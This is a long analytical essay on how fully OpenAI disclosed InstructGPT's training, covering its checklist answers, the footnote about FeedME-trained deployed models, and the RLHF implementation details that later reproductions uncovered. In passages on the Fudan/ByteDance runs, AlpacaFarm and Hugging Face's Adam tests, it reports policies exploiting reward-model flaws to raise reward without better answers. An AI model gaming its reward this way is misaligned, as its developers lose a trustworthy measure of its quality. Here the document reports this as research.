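The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged in a conference checklist that they had not released the code and data needed to reproduce their results. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to its January 2022 announcement that it had used a different method from the paper's to train the InstructGPT models available through its API. Many researchers missed the footnote, and OpenAI does not seem to have named the method until late 2022.

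### The conference checklist

The NeurIPS version of the paper includes the conference's checklist of questions about openness and ethics. This table compares Ouyang and colleagues' main answers with what they published.

| Did the authors provide this? | Their answer | What they published |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and instructions to reproduce the main results | No | A description of the method, but no training code or data |
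| All training details | Yes | Most settings, but not the policy's final learning rate |
| Error bars | Yes | 95% confidence intervals |
| Total compute and type of hardware | No | Compute for two final models, but no hardware |
| New assets, such as data or models | No | Samples of model outputs, in a separate repository |
| Full instructions given to participants | No | Full instructions for evaluations, but not for training data |
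| Risks to participants | No | The types of content labelers had to flag, but not the risks to them |
| Wages and total spending on participants | No | A labeler satisfaction survey |

Most of the answers are accurate. However, the researchers overstated their disclosure when they said they had specified all the training details. They also said they had not included the full labeling instructions, and that the appendix had only excerpts because the full text was very long. But the caption under one excerpt links to the complete instructions for evaluations on customers' prompts, and the toxicity instructions appear in full. Their answer is correct only for the instructions for the training data, and length doesn't explain that omission, since they could have linked to those too.

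The paper's checklist answer on error bars is accurate but easy to read too much into. The checklist gives repeated runs with different random seeds as an example of what error bars might cover, but the intervals around InstructGPT's win rates presumably reflect only how precisely the labelers' votes measured one trained model. If so, a team could use the same training procedure with a different seed and get a result outside the published interval.

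The researchers also answered "No" when asked whether they had described risks to participants and linked to any approval from an institutional review board (a committee that reviews research on people). The question was relevant because labelers had to read and flag sexual and violent text. The answer shows that the paper does not cover these risks, but not whether OpenAI assessed them or what support it offered labelers.

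The researchers added short remarks to four of their checklist answers, including those on compute, instructions and wages. They added none to the answer on code and data, so the checklist gives no reason why OpenAI withheld them.

### What OpenAI put on GitHub

OpenAI created a GitHub repository for InstructGPT on 25 January 2022, two days before the announcement. OpenAI lists four items there:

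- a model card
- samples from GPT-3 and InstructGPT on public benchmarks
- a link to the instructions for the final evaluations on customers' prompts
- a link to the instructions for rating toxic text

The repository has no training code, model weights, customer prompts, demonstrations or rankings. It is about one megabyte, whereas the 1.3 billion parameters of the smallest InstructGPT model would take up about 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes each.

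Outsiders can use the samples to check some of the benchmark scores by comparing the models' answers with the reference answers. The samples don't help them check InstructGPT's headline win rate over GPT-3, which would require the customers' prompts, both models' answers and the labelers' choices. OpenAI published only a few examples of these.

OpenAI had released much more from its 2020 summarization project. With *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, it published a filtered set of Reddit posts, code for running its trained models but not for training them, and 64,832 human comparisons, each with an ID for the worker who made it. Outsiders could therefore train a reward model on the same comparisons OpenAI had used.

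### A later figure for labor

In a later blog post, *Our approach to alignment research* (24 August 2022), OpenAI published one number missing from the paper, the roughly 20,000 hours of human feedback used to fine-tune InstructGPT. OpenAI also wrote that the fine-tuning took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3, consistent with the 1.8% calculated from the paper's figures.

About 40 people working 40 hours a week would reach 20,000 hours in 12.5 weeks. The supervised and reward model datasets contain about 65,000 labeled prompts, including validation prompts. If the hours covered only these, labelers would have averaged about 18 minutes per prompt, which is believable for rating and ranking up to nine answers.

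This is a rough check because OpenAI did not say what it counted. The total might include the final evaluations, and the researchers generated many of the few-shot prompts automatically from a smaller number of instructions. OpenAI did not publish the actual pay rates, but 20,000 hours of labor would cost $200,000 at $10 an hour and $600,000 at $30 an hour.

### The footnote about the deployed models

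In the main text of its January announcement, OpenAI called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its "core technique" for training InstructGPT. It then said that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default on its API.

OpenAI qualified that last statement in a footnote, labeled B. It wrote that the deployed models were updated versions trained on the same human feedback data, using a "similar but slightly different training method" that it would describe in a forthcoming publication. The IC3 DevOps copy of the model card has a similar notice under "Model version".

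OpenAI was therefore using the name "InstructGPT" for two groups of models. In the paper, it normally means the PPO-ptx models, while on the API it meant models whose training OpenAI had not described.

This mattered for safety as well as research. The model card, written for developers using the API, refers them to the paper for results on truthfulness and toxicity. Developers who wanted to know how often the deployed model made things up would find figures for a related model instead. The two models may have behaved alike, but neither the announcement nor the model card includes a comparison showing this.

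OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised account. It eventually named the method, FeedME, and defined it in one sentence on its "Model index for researchers" web page. According to the index, OpenAI used FeedME to train text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, two of the main InstructGPT models on the API, and PPO to train text-davinci-003.

### How FeedME differs from reinforcement learning

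FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on two sources of text: demonstrations that people wrote, and model outputs that labelers gave the top score for overall quality, 7 out of 7. For the moon-landing prompt, it would work like this:

1. Several existing models answer the prompt.
2. Labelers rate each answer from 1 to 7.
3. OpenAI keeps the answers rated 7 and discards the others.
4. It adds these to the human demonstrations and fine-tunes a model on the combined set.

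InstructGPT's labelers scored each answer from 1 to 7 before ranking the answers. OpenAI could have reused those scores for FeedME, which would fit its statement that the deployed models used the same human feedback data.

Suppose three answers get ratings of 7, 5 and 2. FeedME trains the model only on the answer rated 7. The paper's reward model would also learn that the 5 was better than the 2, and PPO would then make answers that scored worse than expected less likely. FeedME has no reward model or KL penalty. OpenAI chooses all the examples before training starts, and the training never penalizes bad answers.

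The two approaches do have a mathematical connection. Suppose the reward R(x, y) is 1 if labelers rate the answer 7 and 0 otherwise. The simplest form of reinforcement learning changes the model in the direction of:

E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes this answer more likely, and E is an average over answers the model writes. Rejected answers have a reward of 0, so they don't change the model. Each accepted answer changes the model exactly as supervised fine-tuning on that answer would.

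If the current model had written all the samples, the first update on them would point in the same direction under reinforcement learning and FeedME. Later updates would differ, because in reinforcement learning the updated model writes new answers, while in FeedME the examples stay the same. But the samples OpenAI used came from other models. Jan Leike, one of the InstructGPT project's team leads, said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models, meaning models without this kind of fine-tuning. He was replying to a commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 correction to an online post about text-davinci-002.

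"Slightly different" is a fair description of the data, since both methods use demonstrations and human judgments of model outputs. But it understates the difference in the training algorithm, because FeedME did not use reinforcement learning.

### When the model index appeared

Evidence from the time suggests that OpenAI published the index in late November 2022, but a participant in a 2025 dispute about it says it was October.

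The author of *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* had just discovered footnote B and believed it was all OpenAI had published about the difference. The correction was apparently online by 23 November, the date of another post that links to it. A later comment under the correction describes the index as just released and says that it covers text-davinci-003. OpenAI released that model on 28 November, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*

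The version of the page that covers text-davinci-003 therefore probably dates from 28 November or soon after. OpenAI could have published an earlier version in October and updated it. If so, someone who was looking for exactly this information missed it. OpenAI has since removed the page, but an archived copy survives.

The index is good evidence of which broad method OpenAI used for each model listed. OpenAI knew how it had trained the models and had no obvious reason to claim a simpler method than the one it had been promoting. Scale AI, which supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003, described the two methods in the same way. But Scale AI referred readers to the index for details, so it may only have been repeating OpenAI's account.

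The index is much less useful for explaining why a model behaves as it does. Its definition of FeedME doesn't give the number of samples, their share of the training data, or which models generated them. OpenAI also cautioned that models trained with the same method might have used different data, because it generally used the best data available at the time. Readers can't assume, then, that footnote B's "same human feedback data" also applies to text-davinci-002, which came out after the announcement. That model was also built on GPT-3.5, a newer base model than the paper's GPT-3. OpenAI had not publicly used the name GPT-3.5 before the index.

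### What researchers got wrong in the meantime

The corrected post was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Mode collapse is when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs even when many others would be reasonable. For example, a model asked to pick a random number from 1 to 100 might choose the same one almost every time. The author had found that text-davinci-002 was unreasonably confident in very specific outputs, and attributed this to RLHF.

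This was a sensible guess. A model trained to predict text does best when its confidence matches how often it is right, so it should spread its probability over many continuations when the text could go many ways, but one trained to maximize a reward can do well by always giving the same high-scoring answer. The behavior looked so much like an effect of reinforcement learning that the author became more confident that OpenAI had used it.

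Several sources whom the author considered credible then said that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the author apologized for helping to spread the mistake. The author had discussed the model's odd behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and none had objected. The same assumption was common in other articles and on Twitter.

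The observations were still valid, but they were evidence about a different training method. The author suggested that readers replace "RLHF" with "mystery method". The author also pointed to cases where RLHF did seem to cause mode collapse, and concluded that at least one other method could lead to the same behavior.

Even that conclusion depends on where the FeedME samples came from. A commenter pointed out that if a model trained with RLHF had written them, fine-tuning might have reproduced that model's behavior, making RLHF an indirect cause of the mode collapse. Leike's answer doesn't settle this, because "previously trained models" could include models trained with RLHF, models trained only on demonstrations, and earlier FeedME models.

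In its August post, OpenAI wrote that some customers found InstructGPT's responses "significantly less creative" than those of the pretrained models, a related problem that its benchmark tests had not revealed. This supports the view that fine-tuning had made the deployed models' outputs narrower, but it does not help identify which part of the training was responsible.

One commenter proposed comparing the original GPT-3 model (davinci), text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The comparison would not cleanly separate them, because text-davinci-002 differs from davinci in its base model as well as its fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003 may have used newer data. Another commenter thought researchers would need to train their own models with different methods on known data, because they could not find out what data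 OpenAI had trained its models on.

Scale AI compared text-davinci-002 with the newer text-davinci-003. When the prompt had no solved examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate at identifying the sentiment of 250 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. With four solved examples, text-davinci-002 did slightly better, at 91.6% compared with 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. When asked for a one-sentence summary, text-davinci-003 wrote 42 words on average and text-davinci-002 wrote 23.

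These results are consistent with PPO having made the model wordier and better at following bare instructions, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of PPO from that of any change in the data. Scale AI also had a commercial interest in showing that its human feedback had improved the model.

### Whether OpenAI misled its readers

The argument resumed in February 2025 in an online thread titled *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*. The person who started the thread called the episode "a pretty definitive case of lying" and said it had reduced their trust in OpenAI's statements about its research.

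Someone replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied about text-davinci-002 being the same model as InstructGPT, but agreed that anyone who did not read the documentation very carefully could easily think the two were the same. They added that individual researchers had tried to clear up the confusion, but OpenAI as an organization had done little.

The accuser answered that many people had made this mistake, and challenged the other person to name anyone who had avoided it between the January announcement and the index. Leike's public clarification came too late to count. The accuser said OpenAI had lied, or at least been extremely misleading, for ten months, but was less sure about the period after the index appeared.

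Footnote B is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor. It is attached to the sentence announcing the deployed models, and the model card has the same notice. A company trying to hide the difference would have had little reason to mention it in both places. The accuser's challenge shows that the notice did not work, but not that OpenAI intended it to fail.

The footnote is a weaker defense of what OpenAI wrote later in the August post, which has no similar qualification. There, OpenAI called reinforcement learning from human feedback "our main technique for aligning our deployed language models today" and identified InstructGPT as the class of models it meant. According to the index, OpenAI had used FeedME to train the main InstructGPT models then on its API, so the quoted claim is inaccurate if taken literally.

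A more charitable reading is that the three people who wrote the post, all of whom had worked on the InstructGPT paper, were using "RL from human feedback" loosely for any training based on human ratings. Another is that models trained with RLHF wrote many of the FeedME samples, but OpenAI has not published enough about the samples for readers to judge this.

The public record supports the charge that OpenAI misled many readers, but not that it meant to. Proving a lie would require evidence of what the people who wrote these statements knew and intended, such as internal messages or testimony. OpenAI could easily have prevented the confusion by stating in the main text of the January announcement that it had trained the deployed models with supervised fine-tuning, not PPO.

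## What attempts to reproduce the pipeline found missing

Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the InstructGPT experiment exactly, because the company did not release GPT-3's weights, the customers' prompts, or the labelers' answers and rankings. Outside teams have run the same three stages on other models and data, and several got them to work. They also found many small programming decisions that the paper does not mention, a few of which can ruin a model.

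### An easier OpenAI project to copy

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) is the most detailed public reproduction of an OpenAI RLHF pipeline, though it does not attempt to reproduce InstructGPT. It gives three reasons why open-source developers had struggled to copy OpenAI's pipeline: small details in reinforcement learning code can make training unstable, answers to open-ended instructions are hard to judge (particularly 800 lines of code), and each run takes so long that developers cannot try many variations. All three problems would remain even if OpenAI released its weights and data.

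They therefore reproduced OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, in which a model condenses a Reddit post into a sentence or two. Bad summaries usually omit, misstate or invent something, which a judge can check quickly, and short texts shorten training runs. OpenAI had also published the posts and the human comparisons. The drawback is that summarization doesn't cover the variety of requests that set InstructGPT apart from the earlier project.

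The researchers trained models from the public Pythia family with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 116,722 posts with human-written summaries for supervised fine-tuning, 92,858 comparisons for the reward model, and 1 million episodes for PPO. OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate at each stage, but the researchers used 3e-6 throughout. They trained each size with four random seeds and had GPT-3.5 compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones.

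Larger models did better at every stage. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 62.8% at 1B to 68.9% at 6.9B, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B policies also beat the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released. The PPO policies generally wrote longer summaries than the SFT models, and the extra length could have biased GPT-3.5's judgments, but the PPO policies still won when the researchers compared summaries of similar length.

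Two of the four 1B runs failed, producing policies that earned high rewards but drifted far from the SFT model. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, and one sample ran whole sentences together without spaces. These runs differed from the other two only in their random seed, so even a complete list of settings does not guarantee a good model. The 1B reward model was probably part of the problem, since it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, compared with 77% for the 6.9B reward model.

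Huang and colleagues list 25 details, including six about the dataset, ten about the reward model and six about PPO. Some are observations rather than instructions, but the count suggests that much of the difficulty comes before reinforcement learning begins.

### Starting from OpenAI's own code

Shengyi Huang, who led that project, had earlier co-written Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). It covers OpenAI's 2019 experiments, in which GPT-2 models learned to continue a text in a positive or vividly descriptive style. OpenAI had published the training code for these experiments, so the team could run the original code and compare their own against it.

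Some of OpenAI's data had become corrupted or lost, so the reproduction team substituted similar datasets. The old code worked only on a machine with eight GPUs of one particular type, and only Amazon rented out such machines. Once the old code was running, the team recorded its prompts, answers and rewards, fed them to the new program, and looked for differences. In the end, the two programs produced nearly identical learning curves.

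The team did not try to reproduce the 2019 project's summarization results. One run took almost four days at $31.21 an hour, or about $3,000, and training was brittle. The reward went up, but the model did not become the "smart copier" OpenAI had described, which summarized by choosing sentences to copy. OpenAI's code was therefore enough to match its results on the simple tasks but not, in one attempt, on the harder task of summarization.

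### How a model learns to stop

Many of the details in both studies concern how an answer ends. Language models mark the end of a text with a special end token. Training programs also need padding tokens, because they process texts in batches and have to bring them all to the same length. Developers often save themselves trouble by using the end token as padding too, which causes the following problem:

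1. The program takes a 30-token human summary and adds an end token.
2. It fills the remaining space with padding, which here means more end tokens.
3. It leaves all padding out of the loss, so that the model does not waste effort learning to predict it.
4. It can't tell the real end token from the padding, so it leaves that out as well.

When the end-of-text token is also used for padding, the model never learns to predict the end of a summary and often keeps writing after it should have stopped. Using a separate padding token fixes this. The InstructGPT paper does not mention padding, and a team copying its pipeline with this shortcut might get a model that explains the moon landing in three good sentences and then moves on to an unrelated topic.

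A reproduction also needs a rule for handling unfinished answers, because an answer that reaches the length limit without an end token has no valid score. The summarization reward model is trained to score a text only at its end token, and its output at any other token is meaningless. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the output is −1.83 two tokens before the end token, 0.24 one token before it, and 0.65 at the end token itself.

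OpenAI's 2019 program gave a fixed score of −1 to any answer that did not end properly. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did the same in 2020, because its released model always finished its summaries within the 48-token limit. In their version, the policy generates a fixed number of tokens, and the program cuts the text at the first end token and scores what is left, or gives −1 if there is no end token. This "EOS trick" (for "end of sequence") gives every answer a defined reward and discourages rambling.

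A score of −1 penalizes unfinished summaries only if complete ones usually score higher. One complete summary from the 1B SFT model scored −3.4 under the 6.9B reward model, and a policy that usually wrote summaries like that would score higher by never finishing them.

Ouyang and colleagues limited InstructGPT's answers to about 1,000 tokens but do not say how they scored an answer that reached the limit. Customers often asked for stories and other long texts, so answers could have reached it regularly early in training. *VinePPO* lists the EOS trick among the details that worked best in its experiments, so the trick is useful beyond summarization.

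### The scale of the reward

Reward normalization is a detail that Ouyang and colleagues did state, and Huang and colleagues likewise shifted their scores so that human summaries averaged zero. In 2019 OpenAI had also rescaled the scores so that their standard deviation (σ) was 1:

new score = g × old score + b, where g = 1/σ and b = −μ/σ

Here μ is the average of the old scores. If μ is 3 and σ is 2, an old score of 5 becomes 0.5 × 5 − 1.5 = 1.

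Rescaling a reward model's scores, unlike shifting them, changes the differences between answers. If the scores are halved, a KL penalty with the same coefficient counts twice as much relative to the reward. InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02 is therefore hard to interpret without the spread of its reward model's scores, which the researchers did not publish. A team with a different reward model would have to tune the coefficient again.

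OpenAI's 2019 program also rescaled the rewards within each minibatch during PPO, a step known as whitening. It divided each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation, then added the average back. This can magnify small differences. In Hugging Face's example, nine rewards between 1.2 and 2.0 range from 0.05 to 3.15 after whitening.

Huang and colleagues trained policies with and without reward whitening. The whitened policies wrote shorter summaries and had lower win rates when GPT-3.5 was the judge, but among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well. Whitening had mainly changed the length of the summaries, and a team looking only at win rates could easily mistake that change for a loss of quality. Ouyang and colleagues do not say whether they whitened InstructGPT's rewards.

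### Dropout and the optimizer

PPO compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability when the policy generated the answer. Before the first update, the ratio of the two should be exactly 1. Dropout randomly alters the model on each run, so the probabilities differ even though the policy has not been updated. It also makes the measured KL divergence unreliable.

The InstructGPT paper reports a dropout rate of 0.2 for supervised fine-tuning but does not give one for PPO. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off in every stage, and OpenAI had turned it off for policy training in 2019. An expert would probably know to do the same, but a newcomer might reuse the 0.2 rate for PPO.

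The strangest detail in the Hugging Face study concerns Adam, the update rule that OpenAI used for InstructGPT as well. Adam divides each parameter's average recent gradient by a measure of how large its gradients have been, plus a tiny constant, ε, that prevents division by zero. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two main software libraries for training neural networks, add ε at different points in the calculation. After rearranging, the two updates are:

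PyTorch: learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

TensorFlow: learning rate × m / (√v + ε/√(1 − β₂^t))

- m is the average recent gradient and v is the average squared gradient, both corrected for having started at zero.
- t is the number of updates so far.
- β₂ controls how slowly the average in v changes.

With β₂ at 0.999, a common default, TensorFlow's version of ε is effectively about 32 times as large on the first update. Where gradients are small, it therefore takes much smaller first steps, even if a developer has copied every setting from one library to the other. OpenAI's 2019 program used TensorFlow. Hugging Face measured how far the policy had moved after the first two epochs:

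| Measure | OpenAI's program | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of token updates clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest increase in a token's probability | 1.23 times | 1.81 times | 1.25 times |

The difference hardly affected the final performance of the small GPT-2 model. With GPT-2 XL, a larger version, PyTorch's Adam caused spikes in KL divergence that suggested the policy was exploiting the reward model.

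The InstructGPT paper gives Adam's β₂ as 0.95 but omits ε and the library. With that β₂, the gap between libraries starts at a factor of 4.5 and almost disappears within 50 updates, so the omission probably mattered less for InstructGPT than the 2019 measurements suggest.

Other details from the old code do not matter for InstructGPT. In 2019, for example, OpenAI had to adjust its probability calculations for the sampling temperature, and Hugging Face found in an informal test that training got worse without the adjustment. InstructGPT's policy sampled at temperature 1, where the adjustment has no effect.

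### Reproductions with assistants

Other teams tried the pipeline on assistants that answer general requests, which is closer to what InstructGPT did. Researchers at Fudan University and ByteDance describe one such attempt in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They ran ordinary PPO on a 7B Chinese-language model, and it collapsed. The reward rose and the training loss stabilized, as they would in a successful run, but people and GPT-4 judged the answers no better. The policy had learned patterns that exploited flaws in the reward model.

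Three other measurements did reveal the problem. The answers got longer, the policy assigned unusually high probability to its own wording, and it moved far from the SFT model. The reward model's accuracy could also be misleading. After only 200 training steps, the model was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, but PPO with the 200-step version gave poor results.

The team then tested many reinforcement learning tricks and combined the most effective ones in a version named PPO-max. It normalizes and clips the rewards, keeps the KL penalty, limits the size of updates, and starts training the value function before the policy. Annotators compared the English PPO-max model with its SFT starting point. On harmlessness prompts, they preferred PPO-max 62% of the time and the SFT model 5%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. The rest were ties. The team aimed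 for stable training rather than the best possible model, and did not study how its findings would change with model size.

The same experiments suggest that not every detail is worth disclosing. Ouyang and colleagues say that their value function started as a copy of the reward model, but the Fudan and ByteDance team got similar results whether they started theirs from the reward model or the SFT model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that other groups have started from either of these models or from the base model.

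*AlpacaFarm*, a Stanford-led study, reproduced InstructGPT's stages on a small scale. It fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations, collected 10,000 human comparisons, and set aside 20,000 prompts for PPO, roughly following InstructGPT's proportions. Like OpenAI, it screened annotators by how often they agreed with the researchers. It kept 16 of 34 candidates, paid them a median of $21 an hour, and spent about $3,000 on the comparisons.

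Annotators then compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, OpenAI's PPO model. They preferred the open SFT model's answers 44% of the time and the open PPO model's 55%. This is good evidence that InstructGPT's last two stages work on an open model with far less data than OpenAI had. But the PPO model's answers were much longer, and the annotators tended to prefer long answers, so part of the gain may come from length.

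The team also tried a simplified FeedME, in which it fine-tuned the model on whichever of two answers people preferred. This model won only 38% of the time, less often than the SFT model it started from. The result does not show that OpenAI's version was ineffective, because OpenAI kept only samples with top ratings, while the better of two answers can still be bad.

Another *AlpacaFarm* experiment suggests that how long a team can run PPO before the win rate falls depends on how noisy its labels are. With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy began to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The same happened with labels from a varied group of simulated annotators with random errors added, but not with labels from a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt. InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes may therefore have suited only its own labelers.

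Software developers have also made the pipeline easier to run. Yao and colleagues released a script that takes a public model through all three InstructGPT stages. Training a 13B model with a 350M reward model took 13.6 hours on one eight-GPU machine, including 10.8 hours for PPO. They put the PPO stage for a 175B model at 20 hours and $5,120 on 64 GPUs.

That figure does not cover the full price of repeating InstructGPT, because the benchmark used about 132,000 prompts once each, roughly half of InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes, and left out the earlier stages and all the human labor. The benchmarks also measure speed and only illustrate quality with sample conversations, so they do not show that the script produces a model as good as OpenAI's. OpenRLHF, an open-source project from 2024, addressed the same engineering problem by running the policy, reward model and other parts on separate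 GPUs, which allows training of models with 70 billion parameters or more. Both projects provide a way to run the pipeline but leave the choice of settings largely to the user.

Those choices vary widely across five later papers. One of them, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), compares PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

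| Work | Policy learning rate | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Not stated | 0.02 |
| *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* | 5e-7 | 0.05 |
| Huang and colleagues | 3e-6 | 0.05 |
| *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* | 1e-5 | 0.1 |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | 1e-6 | 0.0325 or 0.05 |
| *VinePPO* | 1e-6 | 0.0001 |

The highest learning rate is 20 times the lowest, and the KL coefficients differ by a factor of 1,000. The project with the lowest coefficient rewards correct answers, and a policy can't exploit that reward as easily as a learned one. Disclosing InstructGPT's learning rate would have helped others check OpenAI's work, but anyone training a different model would still have had to search for their own rate.

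### Whether anyone needs PPO

Much of this know-how is unnecessary if a simpler algorithm works as well. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that PPO solves a problem that does not arise with language models. Its inventors designed it for programs that start out acting at random, where one bad update can ruin training. A fine-tuned language model already writes sensible text and puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step.

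"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) tested PPO by removing parts of it. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and training went no worse without it. The paper also varied λ, the advantage-estimation setting that the InstructGPT paper leaves out. Reward was highest with λ at 1 and fell steadily as λ got smaller, so 1 looks like a safe guess for a team reproducing the pipeline.

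Ahmadian and colleagues then replaced PPO with REINFORCE, a much older algorithm that treats a whole answer as one action. Its update is the simple one compared with FeedME earlier, except that it subtracts a baseline, b, from the reward, R:

(R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The baseline can be the average reward so far. An answer becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

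A variant named RLOO, short for "REINFORCE Leave-One-Out", generates several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each answer's baseline. Suppose four explanations of the moon landing earn rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 0:

- The first has a baseline of (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.33, so its advantage is 2.67.
- The second has a baseline of (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1, so its advantage is 0.
- The other two each have a baseline of (3 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.33, so their advantage is −1.33.

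This requires no value function, so there is one less large model to train and keep in memory. GPT-4 judged the results against existing answers, with these win rates:

| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE with average-reward baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
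| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO beat PPO in every comparison, but the PPO results look suspiciously weak. In the dialogue test with Llama, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and about 60 for RLOO, which suggests something went wrong in training. Huang and colleagues also used PPO on Reddit summaries with Pythia 6.9B, and their best model won nearly 80% of the time. They used a different judge, so the figures are not directly comparable, but well-tuned PPO may be about as good as RLOO.

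If so, the results support both sides. They suggest that PPO skill is scarce, since a team of specialists apparently struggled to get PPO to perform at its best, but also that a newcomer can do without it, since the same team did well with an algorithm that takes a few lines to describe. The experiments used models of about 7B parameters and no human judges, so they don't show whether OpenAI could have used a simpler algorithm at 175B.

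A simpler algorithm such as RLOO would still depend on most of the other details, including a good reward model, a KL penalty on the right scale, a proper padding token and a rule for unfinished answers.

### How much of the gap open recipes have closed

A team that wants to build an instruction-following model can now use a published pipeline instead of reconstructing OpenAI's from a paper. In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released the data, code and trained models for Tülu 3, a complete process for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. In January 2025 it applied that process to a model with 405 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest InstructGPT model. With Olmo 3, in November 2025, it also released the pretraining data and intermediate versions of the models, so outsiders can follow the process from raw text to finished assistant.

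Unlike InstructGPT, both recipes follow supervised fine-tuning with DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Much of the preference data for Tülu 3 came from GPT-4o's ratings of other models' answers rather than from a team of labelers. The recipes close the practical gap partly by avoiding the part of OpenAI's project that is hardest to copy, the months of work with about 40 labelers.

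Like the public datasets, they do not help anyone check OpenAI's own results.

### What insiders say about tacit know-how

In May 2024 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and an author of the InstructGPT paper, discussed post-training (everything a company does to a model after pretraining) in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said it was complex and required many skilled people and a lot of tacit and organizational knowledge, which he thought gave the leading companies something of a moat. He said that people who do the work well tend to understand the whole process, from the algorithms to data collection.

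Schulman worked at OpenAI at the time, and the company benefits if investors and rivals believe that its skills are hard to copy. But he also said that smaller companies could largely catch up by training on the outputs of other companies' models or using those models as judges. That claim is more convincing because it goes against OpenAI's interest, and Tülu 3's use of GPT-4o later that year supports it. He was describing the much larger operation behind ChatGPT in 2024, so his account is only indirect evidence about the InstructGPT team.

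Outsiders have described similar difficulties. The Fudan and ByteDance team wrote that the cost of trial and error kept researchers from attempting reinforcement learning, and Ahmadian and colleagues say that tuning PPO takes niche expertise. Both groups stand to gain from such claims, since a fix or a simpler algorithm looks more valuable if the original is hard to use. The failed runs that several teams published are better evidence than general statements about the skill required.

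In a 2022 study of how models like GPT-3 spread to other developers, Ben Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was access to computing power, followed by a lack of machine learning and engineering expertise. Cottier studied pretraining, which takes far more computing power than InstructGPT's fine-tuning did, so a lack of expertise may well have been a larger part of the problem for teams copying InstructGPT.

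### What a longer paper could have passed on

Much of what the reproductions uncovered is easy to write down. OpenAI would have needed only half a page to state the policy's learning rate, ε, the dropout rate during PPO, the use of whitening, the spread of the reward scores and the rule for unfinished answers. The InstructGPT team presumably knew these details or could have looked them up in its code.

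Code is a better record of such details than prose. OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper gives the distribution of the random starting values in the reward model's last layer as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the size of the model's internal vectors. Huang and colleagues call this a typo because the released code uses 1/√(d + 1), but it may not be one. The second number usually means the variance, and a variance of 1/(d + 1) is the same as a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1). Only the code confirms that reading, and a reader who took the number for the standard deviation would start with values about 45 times too small in a model with d = 2,048.

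Other knowledge is harder to put in a paper, but publishing failed runs makes it easier to share. An experienced researcher might have sensed from a few odd samples that a run was going wrong even though its reward was rising. After the Fudan and ByteDance team published its collapsed runs, a beginner could watch answer length and KL divergence for signs of the same problem. The InstructGPT paper reported several failures, such as the learning rates at which training diverged, but it did not describe what a failing run looked like before it broke down.

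The work with labelers probably depended most on practice. The researchers had to notice when two labelers read an instruction differently, decide which reading they wanted, and explain it so that all the labelers applied it the same way. Publishing the questions and answers from the shared chat room would have passed on many of those decisions, but it would not have taught another team to recognize new misunderstandings arising from its own labelers and prompts.

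## How outsiders judged the disclosure

Some people who worry about advanced AI have faulted OpenAI for revealing too much about training models with human feedback, because they think this kind of research brings dangerous systems closer. Open-science researchers object that OpenAI revealed too little for anyone outside the company to check the results. Both complaints could be right, because it takes much less information to persuade a rival to try a method than to let a skeptic verify it.

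### OpenAI's reason for publishing

In August 2022, five months after the preprint, OpenAI committed to "openly sharing our alignment research when it's safe to do so", in the same post that reported the 20,000 hours of human feedback. It argued that unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, could endanger everyone, and that preventing this might take all of humanity working together. It therefore wanted every AGI developer to use the best alignment techniques, and to be open about how well its own techniques worked.

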